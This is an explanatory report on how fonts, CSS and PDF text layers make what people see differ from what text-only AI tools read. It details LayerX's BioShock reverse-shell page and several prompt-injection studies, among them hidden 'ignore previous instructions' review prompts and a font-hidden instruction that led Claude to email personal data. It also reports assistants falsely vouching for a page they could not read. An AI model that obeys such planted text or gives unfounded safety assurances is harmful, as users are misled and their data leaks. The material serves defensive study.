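# How malicious content in fonts, images and page styling evades AI security tools that read only text

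## What people see and what text-only AI tools read

Web pages, emails and PDF documents reach a computer as characters and markup, called the source text. A browser, mail program or document viewer draws the source text on the screen as the rendered view, which is what people read. Many AI assistants, summarisers and threat detectors are text-only tools, meaning they analyse the source text without drawing it.

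The words in the source text are usually the same as the words on the screen, but fonts, images and page styling let an author make them differ. Any difference in meaning between the two is a rendering gap. The security company LayerX used the term for a test page whose font hid the page's instructions from eleven AI assistants. Attackers can use a rendering gap to show people something that a security tool cannot read, or to give the tool text that people never see.

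### From stored characters to pixels

A web page for a bake sale might have a heading, a sentence with the date, a photo of a handwritten price list, and an organiser's note ("check the date with Sam") that the page's styling hides from visitors.

The browser starts with the markup, which labels each piece of content as a heading, a paragraph, an image and so on. From the markup it builds the DOM (document object model), a tree that holds the page's content. The DOM contains the organiser's note, but it has only a reference to the image file for the price list. The browser then reads the CSS, the rules that set the size, colour, position and visibility of content, and combines them with the DOM into a "render tree". According to MDN's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, the render tree leaves out scripts, the page's head section and anything with the CSS rule display: none,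 so the organiser's note is not in it. (Text hidden with visibility: hidden stays in the tree and keeps its space on the page.) Next, the browser works out the size and position of everything in the tree (layout) and turns the result into pixels (painting). It needs the font's letter widths for layout and its letter shapes for painting.

Styling can also add words to a page. Google's *Inner workings of a Renderer Process* gives the example of a CSS rule that adds "Hi!" before a paragraph. The text is part of the page's layout but isn't in the DOM.

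A text-only tool copies the text near the start of this path. The crudest method is to download the markup, strip out the tags and keep the remaining text. For the bake sale, that gives the heading, the date and the organiser's note, with nothing to mark the note as hidden. The prices are missing because they appear only in the photo. A tool with access to a browser can do a bit better if its developer chose the innerText property over the similar textContent. According to MDN's *Node*, textContent returns all the text stored in an element, hidden or not, while innerText takes the styling into account and leaves hidden elements out. But innerText makes the browser recalculate the layout, which can be slow, so a developer with millions of pages to process has some reason to avoid it.

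Even innerText is not the same as what a person sees. MDN's *HTMLElement* compares it to what someone would get by selecting text with the cursor and copying it. That copy would include white text on a white background, and it would contain the underlying characters, whatever shapes the font drew for them. As an exception, a program that requests the innerText of an element the browser isn't drawing at all gets the full stored text, the same as with textContent. A tool that goes through a page element by element could therefore pick up text that its developer meant to exclude.

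### How a font can change the letters

A glyph is the shape that a font draws for a character. Computers store each character as a number called a character code, and a font contains a table called a character map. The map links each character code to the number of a glyph, according to Microsoft's specification for OpenType, a standard font format. In an ordinary font, the code for K leads to a drawing of a K, but only because font designers follow that convention. The map contains only numbers, so a browser can't tell from it whether the glyph looks like a K.

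Suppose a font draws each letter as the one three places earlier in the alphabet, so the codes for K, H, O and R display as H, E, L and O. If a page stores the string KHOOR, a person sees HELLO in the browser, but a text-only tool reads KHOOR. Copying the word into a plain text editor also gives KHOOR.

A good language model would probably decode this particular string, since a shift of three is the textbook example of a cipher. That doesn't help much in general, because a character map can pair codes with shapes in any order, and the pairing is stored in the font file, which a text-only tool doesn't open. The font also scrambles normal words. With the same map, a stored HELLO appears on the screen as EBIIL, so the tool can read a sensible sentence where the person sees nonsense.

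Odd character maps have ordinary uses, so finding one does not prove an attack. Microsoft's specification covers symbol fonts, which draw ornaments instead of letters, and "last-resort" fonts, which draw one placeholder shape for a large range of characters. The problem also extends beyond web pages, because PDF files can carry their own fonts. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, describes font mappings that make the displayed glyphs differ from the extracted characters.

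### The two directions of the gap

In the KHOOR example, people see content that the tool cannot read. A picture of text has the same effect without a font trick. The source text contains only a reference to the image, so the tool needs OCR (optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text into characters) to read the words.

The tool may also read content that people cannot see, like the organiser's note. CSS makes text easy to hide because legitimate pages do it routinely, for instance in closed menus and inactive tabs. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden instructions, lists the general methods: matching the text's colour to its background, covering it with an image, placing it far off the edge of the page, and making it fully transparent.

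A sender trying to get past a filter that classifies emails by their words can move the suspicious words into a picture, where the filter can't read them. The sender can also leave those words in place and add harmless text that only the filter reads, which is called text salting. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) treats this second approach, in which filters see content that recipients can't, as a separate threat.

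Attackers can also use text that people cannot see for indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an AI model reads in order to change what the model does. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that this works because many applications give the model the developer's instructions and outside content together in ordinary language, with no reliable boundary between them. The planted instructions don't have to be hidden, but hiding them makes the person using the tool unlikely to notice them.

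Nearly all prompt injections on the public web are invisible to people. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with a page. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of these injections were hidden, 236 were visible, and most of the rest had been removed. Many of the injections they found are not attacks in the usual sense. Roughly 4,000 come from people trying to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text.

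The table lists the more common ways to hide text in page elements and the step in the drawing process where each takes effect. One injection can use several methods, so the counts overlap.

| Hiding method | Step at which it takes effect | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Text colour close to the background colour | Painting | 2,397 |
| Another element on top of the text | Painting | 1,860 |
| Position outside the visible window | Layout | 1,802 |
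| Extremely small font | Layout | 1,358 |
| Element no more than a pixel wide or high | Layout | 851 |
| display: none or visibility: hidden | Render tree or painting | 281 |
| Clipping | Painting | 108 |

The colour figure is probably too high as a count of invisible text. Khodayari and colleagues included anything with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for body text, so a person could read some of it with effort. The order of the rows still matters to anyone building a tool, because copying a page with innerText removes the text in the display and visibility row, one of the smallest, and little else.

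The same researchers also tested whether the choice of copy changes how a model behaves. They took 100 of the injections, gave 13 models four different copies of each page, and asked for a summary, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the full HTML, and 0.2% with the raw server response. The researchers attribute this to clues in the markup that a piece of text is a comment or doesn't appear on the screen. Stripping the tags removes those clues.

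The HTML and raw-response figures make the tools look better than they are, though. Models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% and 25.8% of those runs, mostly because the copies were too long for them to take in. The fourth copy, a structured snapshot of the page after the browser had rendered it, is a fairer comparison. With that copy, models failed in only 3.5% of runs and followed the instruction in 1.1%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. These rates are for a single summary of a single page, so they are a poor guide to how an agent that goes on to click and type would behave. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

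### Spam before AI assistants

Spammers were hiding text from filters and from readers about twenty years before AI summaries of web pages and emails became common. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, traces image-only spam back to at least January 2003 and cites figures from the email security company IronPort that put image spam at 1% of all spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later. Filter makers added OCR, and spammers responded with random lines across the text, images cut into pieces, and animations. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, proposed a filter that analyses the words inside the images. Text hidden from readers is about as old. Virus Bulletin's *Invisible Ink* (2003) lists white filler words on a white background, and its *The Black Hole* (2003) lists zero-size text that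 breaks up words. By 2018 the email security company Avanan, which Check Point later bought, considered zero-size text a very old and rarely used trick, but then found phishing emails using it against Microsoft's language-analysis filter. Spammers also drew text without an image file by colouring the cells of a table. Virus Bulletin's *Numbers by Painting* (2008) shows a phone number made of black and white cells. Symantec's *"Text with Tables" Technique for Evading Spam Filters* (2009) notes the drawback that even a small amount of text took a 30-kilobyte message. A logo can need far fewer cells. From April 2021 Microsoft tracked two phishing campaigns that reproduced its own four-colour logo with a two-by-two table.

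### Three kinds of tool

How much these techniques affect an AI tool depends on what reaches the model. Text-only tools pass it only characters. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents one such tool, which lets the company's Claude models retrieve web addresses. It fetches a page's full text, extracts the text from PDFs, and doesn't support pages that build their content with JavaScript. The model therefore receives the characters KHOOR without the page's font.

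Other tools, including some phishing detectors, also take a screenshot and give it to a multimodal model (an AI model that takes images as well as text) along with the source text. The model receives HELLO in the screenshot and KHOOR in the text, so it at least has evidence that something is wrong. But it also receives anything hidden in the source text. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of attacks on such detectors, describes instructions hidden in scripts and comments, which browsers don't display, and in images, which a check of the text alone would miss.

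Other tools operate a full browser, where the model can click, type and move between pages. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the model returns a set of actions, and software carries them out and sends back a capture of the updated screen, until the model has no more actions to take. Although a real browser draws every page, whether such a tool has a rendering gap depends on what the browser passes to the model. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that agents may get a screenshot, text from the DOM or the accessibility tree (a description of the page that browsers build for screen readers), or a combination. An agent that works only from the DOM gets KHOOR even while its own browser window displays HELLO. The accessibility tree has the same problem with fonts, because it also carries characters but no letter shapes.

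Developers have practical reasons for using text here. It gives the model a fixed label for each button, whereas with a screenshot the model has to work out coordinates. A screenshot also covers only the part of the page in the window, so, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out, an agent that relies on vision may have to scroll to find a button that a text-based agent already has in its list. But *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that accessibility snapshots sometimes leave out important controls or list them in a confusing order, which is why some designs combine text with screenshots. Phone agents face the same choice. According to *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), the text description of a phone's screen both includes hidden or off-screen elements and omits some of what the screen displays.

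## A web page whose font hid its instructions from eleven AI assistants

LayerX built its test page around the video game BioShock. Large green text on the page promises an "easter egg" (a hidden extra in a game) to anyone who opens a terminal and types in a command. The command starts a reverse shell, a connection from the visitor's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker control the visitor's computer. A wary visitor might ask an AI assistant whether the page's instructions are safe. When LayerX asked eleven assistants in December 2025, all of them answered that the page posed no security concern. LayerX published the results in March 2026.

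### Two texts and one font

Most of the page's source text is BioShock fan fiction in ordinary English. The rest is a short block that looks like base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. The page displays both in a custom font whose character map works as a substitution cipher, so the coded block appears on the screen as readable English and the fan fiction appears as gibberish.

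Suppose a page uses the font from the KHOOR example, which draws each letter as the one three places earlier, and stores ordinary text containing the word GARDEN, followed by the string IHHG WKH FDW. The screen shows the string as FEED THE CAT, but GARDEN becomes DXOABK. A page full of such words would look broken, so the author has to hide the ordinary text. LayerX used CSS to shrink the fan fiction to one pixel and match its colour to the background, while keeping the coded block at a readable size and in a visible colour. Anyone who zoomed in and highlighted the fan fiction would still find only gibberish, because the font scrambles it.

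The page therefore uses the rendering gap in both directions, showing people instructions that the assistant can't read while giving the assistant a story hidden from people.

The font hides the instructions even without the story, but the story gives the assistant something to describe. If the page held only the coded block, an assistant might well reply that it couldn't make sense of it. LayerX found that with pages of fan fiction around the block, the assistants treated the block as noise. The shared theme probably helps too, because an assistant that talks about BioShock sounds as if it has read the page the user sees.

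### Why the page needed no script or browser flaw

This page works with JavaScript turned off and in a fully updated browser, whereas many web attacks depend on JavaScript or a browser bug. It needs neither because the browser only has to load the font that the page asks for and draw the text with it, as it does for the many ordinary sites that use custom fonts.

Blocking scripts doesn't stop the attack, there is no bug to patch, and a scanner that searches the source text for dangerous commands won't find one. The harmful step happens outside the browser, when the visitor types the command into a terminal.

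A visitor who copies the command and pastes it into the terminal gets the stored gibberish, so the page has to ask people to type the command by hand. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) links the page to ClickFix scams, in which criminals persuade people to infect their own devices, and notes that the traditional version relies on a command from the clipboard. Typing an unfamiliar command is more work than pasting it, so the font version would probably lose some victims that an ordinary ClickFix page would fool.

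The same quirk spoils a piece of otherwise good advice. Malwarebytes recommends pasting the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. That works on most scam pages, but on this one the assistant would receive the coded text. The user would have to retype the command or send a screenshot. (A command that changes when someone pastes it is a strong warning in itself, if the person notices.)

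Machine-learning researchers call this kind of attack evasion, meaning that someone alters an input so that a model gets it wrong. The assistant gives a reasonable answer about the text it received, and that text is harmless. LayerX describes the technique as a way to use fonts for prompt injection, but that term doesn't quite fit, because the page contains no instructions for the model and nothing takes over the assistant. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems lists prompt injection and evasion as separate types of vulnerability. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would do nothing against this page.

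### What the test shows

The eleven assistants were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. Leo comes with the Brave browser and Dia is itself a browser, so even an assistant built into a browser evidently may not look at the rendered page. According to LayerX, in many cases the assistant not only called the page safe but also encouraged the user to follow the steps, which it had no way to read.

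LayerX also tried "highly targeted prompts designed to elicit detection", and still no assistant detected the threat. This isn't very surprising, since a hint doesn't give the assistant the missing font. An assistant given a hint could still have said that it couldn't decode part of the page, or that it hadn't seen the page as a visitor would. LayerX reports only whether the assistants detected the threat, so it's unclear how often they gave these more cautious answers.

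LayerX calls all eleven assistants "non-agentic", meaning they fetch and parse a page's HTML without fully rendering it or analysing its fonts. Most of the result follows from that definition, because a tool that doesn't render the page can't read words that appear only when the page is rendered, unless it breaks the cipher. The more informative findings are that eleven fairly prominent products worked this way in December 2025, and that they gave a confident verdict instead of saying they had read only the source text.

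The evidence calls for some caution. LayerX sells browser security, so it gains when people worry about what browsers display. It tested a single page and doesn't say how many times it asked each assistant. If it asked each one once, and all eleven had the same chance of noticing the threat, eleven misses would still be compatible with a detection rate as high as 24% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.76 to the eleventh power is about 0.05.

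A rate that high is unlikely for a tool that only skims the page's text, since asking again doesn't give the model words it never received. But a capable model with enough time can break a simple substitution cipher, so it matters which model versions LayerX used and how long they could reason before answering, and LayerX reports neither.

The test also seems to lack a control. LayerX doesn't report showing the assistants the same page with the instructions stored in plain English. Most would probably have objected to that page, because the command is well known, but if some had approved it, the font wouldn't explain their failure. LayerX didn't test the page on users either, so there is no estimate of how many would ask an assistant about it or type the command after hearing that it was safe.

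The evidence is much narrower than LayerX's opening claim that a custom font can compromise "every AI system in the market", with data leaks and malicious code as possible results. The test excluded tools that receive a screenshot, which would have shown the instructions in readable form. No assistant leaked data or ran code in the demonstration; the user would have run the code. Some press coverage repeated the broader claim. SC Media's *Novel font-rendering attack prevents AI assistants from detecting illicit code*, for example, describes the assistants themselves as at risk of compromise by the hidden commands. The test supports only the claim that, in December 2025, eleven assistants that judged a page by its source text approved it without being able to read its dangerous part.

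### How the vendors responded

LayerX reported the problem to vendors between 14 and 16 December 2025 and published a log of their responses.

| Vendor | Reported | Closed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 16 December | No date given | Accepted the report on 17 December, opened a case and asked for the full 90 days before publication |
| Google (Gemini) | 16 December | 27 January 2026 | Accepted the report on 17 December as P2 (high priority), then closed it, finding no scenario with significant harm to users and too much reliance on social engineering |
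| Anthropic (Claude) | 16 December | 16 December | Social engineering and the content of model responses are out of scope |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 16 December | 17 December | Lacks the required impact, and issues of this kind are out of scope |
| xAI (Grok) | 16 December | 17 December | Out of scope; model issues go to a separate address |
| Perplexity | 14 December | 17 December | A known limitation of language models and not a security vulnerability |
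| Dia | 14 December | 16 December | Out of scope unless the attack automatically steals sensitive data or takes unauthorised actions |

LayerX says that it contacted every affected vendor, but the log has no entries for the makers of Fellou, Genspark, Leo and Sigma. LayerX also slightly oversimplifies the replies when it says that everyone except Microsoft called the issue out of scope. Google kept the report open for six weeks and, when closing it, invited LayerX to send a scenario with more serious consequences. LayerX speculates that Google may have closed the report because a fix would take too much effort, but Google gave a different reason.

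According to LayerX, Microsoft is the only vendor to have fully addressed the issue. LayerX seems to have waited to publish until Microsoft's 90 days, counted from 16 December, ended on 16 March 2026, since Malwarebytes covered the research on 18 March. LayerX doesn't describe what Microsoft changed. Copilot might now render pages before judging them, inspect fonts, or just give more cautious answers, and these changes would protect users to very different degrees. Still, LayerX is criticising the whole industry, so it has little reason to credit one vendor with a fix that didn't happen.

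Microsoft appears to have fixed a problem that its published rules would not normally reward anyone for reporting. It rates prompt injection and evasion as critical or important when an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. A false assurance of safety seems to belong in the second category, and Microsoft's bounty page lists content-related issues among the reports that typically earn no reward. Microsoft evidently decides whether to fix a problem separately from whether to pay a bounty for it.

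### Does a false assurance count as a vulnerability?

Perplexity gave the fullest version of the vendors' argument, saying that the attacker runs no code on its servers, gets no unauthorised access to data and bypasses no login. A person has to run the command by hand, which Perplexity compared to reading bad advice on any website and choosing to follow it. Google's objection was similar.

The argument has some merit, because the page would still work on anyone who trusted it, even if they never consulted an assistant. Vendors also need to limit which wrong answers they treat as vulnerabilities. There are endless ways to get a wrong answer out of a language model, and a security team that treated every one as a vulnerability would have little time for anything else.

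LayerX answers that the assistant helps persuade the user. The attacker exploits the assistant's reputation, and the false reassurance can lead people to do things they would otherwise avoid. Perplexity's comparison is weak on this point, because the person in the scenario doubted the advice, asked for a second opinion and heard that it was fine, rather than simply following bad advice. Perplexity also describes the commands as suggested by an AI system, but they came from the page and the assistant approved them.

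The harm the assistant adds depends on how many more people run the command because it called the command safe, which nobody has measured. In an invented example, 100 visitors ask an assistant about the page. If 5 of them would run the command without any answer, and 30 would run it after hearing that it was safe, the false reassurance adds 25 victims. But people who ask may be so cautious that only 5 would run it either way, in which case the reassurance adds none. Google thinks the harm isn't significant and LayerX thinks it is, but both are guessing at the real figures. A small study with users would do more to settle the dispute than more tests of assistants.

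The vendors also seem to compare the attack to a world where the person has no assistant to ask, while LayerX seems to compare it to an assistant that gives the right answer or says that it can't tell. LayerX's comparison makes the harm look larger, because it also counts people who would have run the command on their own but would have listened to a warning. It also seems fairer for a product that answers the question, because the assistants didn't have to say that the page was safe. Perplexity called the problem a "known limitation", but a company that knows its assistant doesn't see pages as people do has less excuse for letting it tell users that a page is safe.

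Some of the disagreement is about which team should receive the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), in force when LayerX wrote to the company, covers technical faults in Anthropic's own systems, such as ways to slip commands into a database. It excludes social engineering and problems with the content of model responses, so on a plain reading the report was out of scope. But Anthropic also welcomes reports about the safety of its models, and the policy gives a different address for them.

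Google's category of "abuse risks" fits the case better. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish these from security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix. An abuse risk is a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. According to the rules, such risks are often inherent to the feature, so the company should usually keep the feature and add protections. An assistant that gives verdicts on web pages matches this description closely, because a scammer can use it to make a page look trustworthy.

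That doesn't mean Google would pay for the report. In the trade publication SecurityWeek's summary of Google's reward programme for AI products, the eligible phishing attacks are those that plant lasting HTML on Google-branded sites, where other users see it with no warning that it is user-generated. LayerX hosted the page on its own site.

The vendors are probably right that this is not a security vulnerability under their programmes' definitions. It is still a defect, and the attacker's need to persuade the user is a poor reason not to fix it when the user consulted the assistant to avoid being fooled. That reason doesn't apply at all to tools that act on a page automatically, such as a filter that closes alerts without human review, because there is no user to persuade.

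### Since March 2026

On 25 March 2026, about a week after the first coverage, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. This resembles what LayerX was asking for, but most of the listed scenarios involve agents or access to accounts and confidential information. For prompt injection, the attacker's text has to take control of a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the attack has to work at least half the time. The BioShock page doesn't take control of an agent, but it might qualify under a clause that lets OpenAI consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a clear remedy. The announcement doesn't mention fonts or the LayerX report.

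Anthropic's bounty policy dated 7 May 2026 still excludes social engineering and anything to do with the content of model responses, and Anthropic still asks people to email model safety issues to a separate address. If the report were submitted again under this policy, Anthropic would presumably give the same reply.

It is harder to say how the assistants would do now, because nobody seems to have published a retest of the eleven since the original tests in December 2025. KnowBe4's *Custom Fonts Can Trick AI Assistants Into Approving Phishing Sites* (2026), a post from a security training company, said in late March that most AI tools were still susceptible, but it reports no test of its own. Newer models don't automatically solve the problem. If a product passes only the source text to its model, the model still has to break the cipher, or fetch the font and draw the page itself, to read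 the instructions.

A May 2026 experiment with documents suggests that strong models can do both, but often don't try. *Noroboto*, by Tritium, which makes a program for legal documents, describes Word and PDF files whose embedded fonts display different letters from those stored in the text. When the font scrambled an entire document, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in the coding tool Codex at a high effort setting, recovered the text both by solving the substitution cipher and by finding the original letter names, which the testers had left in the font by mistake. The testers then removed the names and made the cipher harder. The leading models still recovered the text when they had tools and time to reason, by rendering the document as an image and running OCR on it. Free models often failed, and some invented the contents, including one that named "Google, Inc." as a party to the agreement.

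The tools did worse when the stored text looked normal. When only part of an agreement was scrambled, some platforms, particularly cheap ones, gave wrong answers about the hidden term in the Word version. In another test, the agreement displayed "Maryland" but stored "Delaware". Given the Word file, every platform that Tritium tried reported that Delaware law applied, and most made the same mistake with the PDF. The testers hypothesize that the tools are "lazy" and accept stored text that looks valid, rather than doing the extra work of drawing the document and reading the image.

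Like the partly scrambled agreement, the BioShock page has a lot of plausible text and one short coded block. If the hypothesis is right, the fan fiction helps hide that block by giving a capable model no reason to look further. The comparison is loose, though. Tritium gives no run counts either, and its files included their fonts, while a web assistant may never receive the font. Tritium's experiment is better evidence of what models with tools can do than of how any of the eleven assistants would handle a web page today.

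Some designers use the same gap defensively. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* describes ShieldFont, a project launched in October 2025 to protect websites from companies that collect text for AI. The site stores the wrong word in selected places and the font displays the right one, so visitors read the real sentences while scrapers collect subtly false ones. ShieldFont does this with a font's substitution rules, which normally join pairs of letters into neater shapes, rather than with the character map. Fstoppers explains that this works because most mass scrapers still read raw HTML. An assistant that reads only the site's source text would pass the false sentences on to its user, even though nobody meant to attack that user. A security tool that treated every mismatch between a font and its text as an attack would also flag the site.

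## PDFs whose extracted text differs from the page a reader sees

Most of the AI platforms Tritium tested named the wrong state's law when they read its altered agreement as a PDF. Researchers have known since at least 2017 that a PDF can show a reader one text and give software another. PDFs allow this in more ways than web pages do.

### Separate paths for drawing and for extracting text

A PDF is closer to a list of drawing commands than to a typed document. The commands pick a font, move to a position on the page and draw characters, and the file usually includes the fonts it needs. The commands represent characters as codes, which don't have to follow any standard numbering. A viewer can draw the page from the codes and the font's shapes without any information about which letters the codes represent.

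A PDF can include a separate table that lists the letter for each character code, so that software can copy or search the text. This table also helps make documents with unusual fonts accessible. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the table is independent of the shapes in the font, and that the PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree. When the table is missing, extraction programs fall back on the names of the glyphs or on the raw codes, and the results vary between programs.

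Suppose a font draws codes 1 to 4 as O, P, E and N, while the table lists them as S, H, U and T. A person reads OPEN and an extraction program returns SHUT. In the KHOOR example, the author had to change the font's character map, but here the font can be ordinary because the false information is in a table that the viewer never uses for drawing. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a passage, a feature meant for accessibility and copying, and some programs return that text instead of the words on the page.

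The order of the text can differ too. Each drawing command in a PDF sets its own position, so a file can draw words, or even single letters, in any sequence. Wermelinger (2025), in the conference talk *Invisible Ink*, illustrates this with "raptor" and "parrot", which have the same six letters, so a file can store them in the order of one word and display the other. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) scrambles the order to get AI-written text past detectors of AI writing without changing how the page looks. Reordering also happens by accident. If a price list has cakes on the left and prices on the right, a program may extract all the cakes and then all the prices, which leaves it unclear which price belongs to which cake.

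A PDF can also contain text that readers don't see. Most of the methods resemble the CSS ones, such as white, transparent or tiny text, but PDF also has a setting that leaves text unpainted. Liu and Ming tried eleven ways of hiding text, and two common extraction libraries, PyPDF and PDFMiner, returned the hidden words every time. Invisible text doesn't prove an attack, though. Wermelinger, an engineer at the software company Pdf Tools, points out that it is very common in PDFs. Scanned documents, for example, often have an invisible layer of OCR text that makes them searchable.

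### PDF Mirage and the services it deceived

In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood, Shen and colleagues used altered fonts to deceive three kinds of automated service. All three extracted the stored text from PDFs and ignored the font, because running OCR on every document would have taken too much computing.

Some academic conferences assign papers to reviewers by comparing the frequent words in a submission with those in each reviewer's own publications. An author who wants a particular reviewer can store that reviewer's typical words in the PDF and use fonts that display the original ones. A paper about bread could store "cakes" wherever the reader sees "bread". Another word may need the same stored letter to display differently, so the author soon needs several fonts. Researchers built their own copy of the assignment system used by INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, with 114 committee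 members from a security conference and 2,094 of their papers. Using 100 other papers, they showed that an author could direct a paper to one chosen reviewer or to several. They did not test this during a real conference.

An attack on the plagiarism checker Turnitin hid copied text by storing gibberish in the file and using a font that displayed it as the copied work. A similarity score of zero would look odd, because honest writing shares common phrases with other documents, so the researchers scrambled only part of the text in ten published papers, aiming for scores between 5% and 15%.

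Markwood and colleagues tested the attack on search engines by masking five well-known papers as gibberish and submitting them to Google, Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo. It worked on every engine except Google, which indexed the papers but later removed them. An advertiser or a distributor of illegal material could use the method to make a document appear in searches for unrelated topics. *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (2025), an extended journal version, also lists Google among the search engines deceived.

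The proposed defence takes less computation than running OCR on a whole document. A program collects the different characters that the document uses from each embedded font, draws each one once, and checks whether OCR recognises it as the character recorded in the file. Markwood and colleagues estimate that this means checking 100 to 2,000 characters, compared with 50,000 to 75,000 in the full text. Because OCR easily confuses lookalikes, such as the Icelandic letter þ and an ordinary p, the program also needs a list of similar shapes to avoid false alarms. In the researchers' tests, the method was faster and more accurate than OCR on the full document. But it checks only whether each character has the right shape, so it would miss white text in an unaltered font and letters drawn in a misleading order.

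### Altered fonts that carry instructions

In 2017 the worst result was a wrong match or a wrong score. With language models, attackers can also use the technique for indirect prompt injection. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fonts that displayed hidden instructions as harmless text. In one example, a user uploads a baseball news article and gets a normal summary, but when the user asks for a more detailed analysis, the model starts giving political opinions.

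The first set of tests used six models: Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. One type of hidden prompt was meant to insert a corporate slogan into the answer, and the other a political view. In PDFs, the slogan prompt succeeded 70% of the time and the political prompt 63%. In web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%. Repeating the instruction raised the success rate from 10% with a single copy to as much as 50%, though the rise was uneven.

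The samples were small. The four format results all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 30 (21, 19, 14 and 6). If each comes from 30 tries, the true rate behind the 70% could be from about 52% to 83%, and the difference between PDFs and web pages for the slogan prompt could be chance. The difference for the political prompt is too large to be chance. Xiong and colleagues think that HTML markup interferes with the hidden prompt. Khodayari and colleagues also saw fewer successes with HTML and credited clues in the markup, but those clues would reveal little about a misleading font, so the cause may be different here.

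In the second set of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had access to a Gmail account and personal data in its chat history, and a hidden instruction told it to email the data to an attacker. Each result comes from 60 tests. With a blunt instruction, the model sent people's names in 50% of tests and phone numbers in 43%, but never sent social security or credit card numbers. When the instruction disguised the request as a routine task, such as making a backup, the rates rose to 92% for names, 90% for phone numbers, 20% for social security numbers and 30% for card numbers. In the researchers' own regression, only the sensitivity of the data had a clear effect, which is hard to reconcile with such large differences between the two wordings.

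Newer models have replaced all seven of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. They are also weak evidence about the effect of fonts, since a visible instruction should have worked about as often on a text-only tool. The altered font hides the instruction from the user and may also get past security software. None of the 60 antivirus products the researchers tried flagged their fonts, which is unsurprising because such software mostly looks for harmful code.

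### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Some authors have hidden white text in manuscripts submitted for peer review, asking any AI reviewer for a positive report. The machine-learning conference ICLR now treats this as research misconduct. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how well such instructions work when a font hides them. They had 12 models review each of 898 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, with and without a hidden instruction. Readers saw something like a copyright notice at the top of the paper, but the extracted text was an instruction to ignore previous instructions and give only a positive review.

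The main measure was the share of a model's low-scoring papers (below 8 out of 10) that rose to a score of at least 8. This share was 67.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 1.8% for GPT-5.4. The overall figure for Gemini 3 Flash is 70.9%, but its results for the three conference years range from 62.6% to 69.4%, so 70.9% can't be their average and about two thirds is a safer estimate.

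Differences in how strictly the models score papers explain part of the gap between them, but not most of it. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 scored nearly every paper below 8, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for fewer than half, and a paper just under 8 needs only a small increase to reach it. But the instruction raised the score by any amount for only 9.5% of GPT-5.4's low-scoring papers, compared with roughly three quarters of Gemini 3 Flash's.

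These results also weaken Xiong and colleagues' suggestion, based on high attack success rates against GPT-4.1, that more capable models may be more vulnerable. Resistance seems to depend more on the developer than on the model's age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash from the year before.

The two studies differ on where an instruction works best. The 2026 figures on position come only from tests with Gemini 3 Flash and ICLR 2023 papers.

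| Position of the instruction | Slogan prompt succeeded (2025) | Political prompt succeeded (2025) | Low-scoring papers raised to 8 or more (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40% | 30% | 67.1% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 48.1% |
| Bottom | 20% | 10% | 87.3% |

The 2025 figures may rest on as few as ten tries each. If so, the slogan prompt's drop from top to bottom is a difference of two successes. The 2026 percentages are consistent with a sample of 79 papers, so they deserve more weight, but they cover one model and one task. Repeating the instruction didn't help in 2026 either. One copy raised 50.6% of the papers to 8 or more, and nine copies raised 45.6%. Wording made the largest difference. An instruction to give 10 out of 10 succeeded with every paper, while one that only asked the model not to mention negatives succeeded with 31.6%. Li and colleagues did not test any defences.

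### False statements without any instruction

A model that ignores planted instructions can still repeat false text. Liu and Ming tested 25 ways of making a PDF's extracted text differ from its page. They planted made-up claims and wrong answers instead of commands, and asked seven commercial AI services to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of the methods. GPT-5.4, which had resisted almost all the instructions in the peer-review study, was vulnerable to 21, the most of any service. The planted text contained no commands, so the model had nothing to refuse and reported the extracted text as the document's content.

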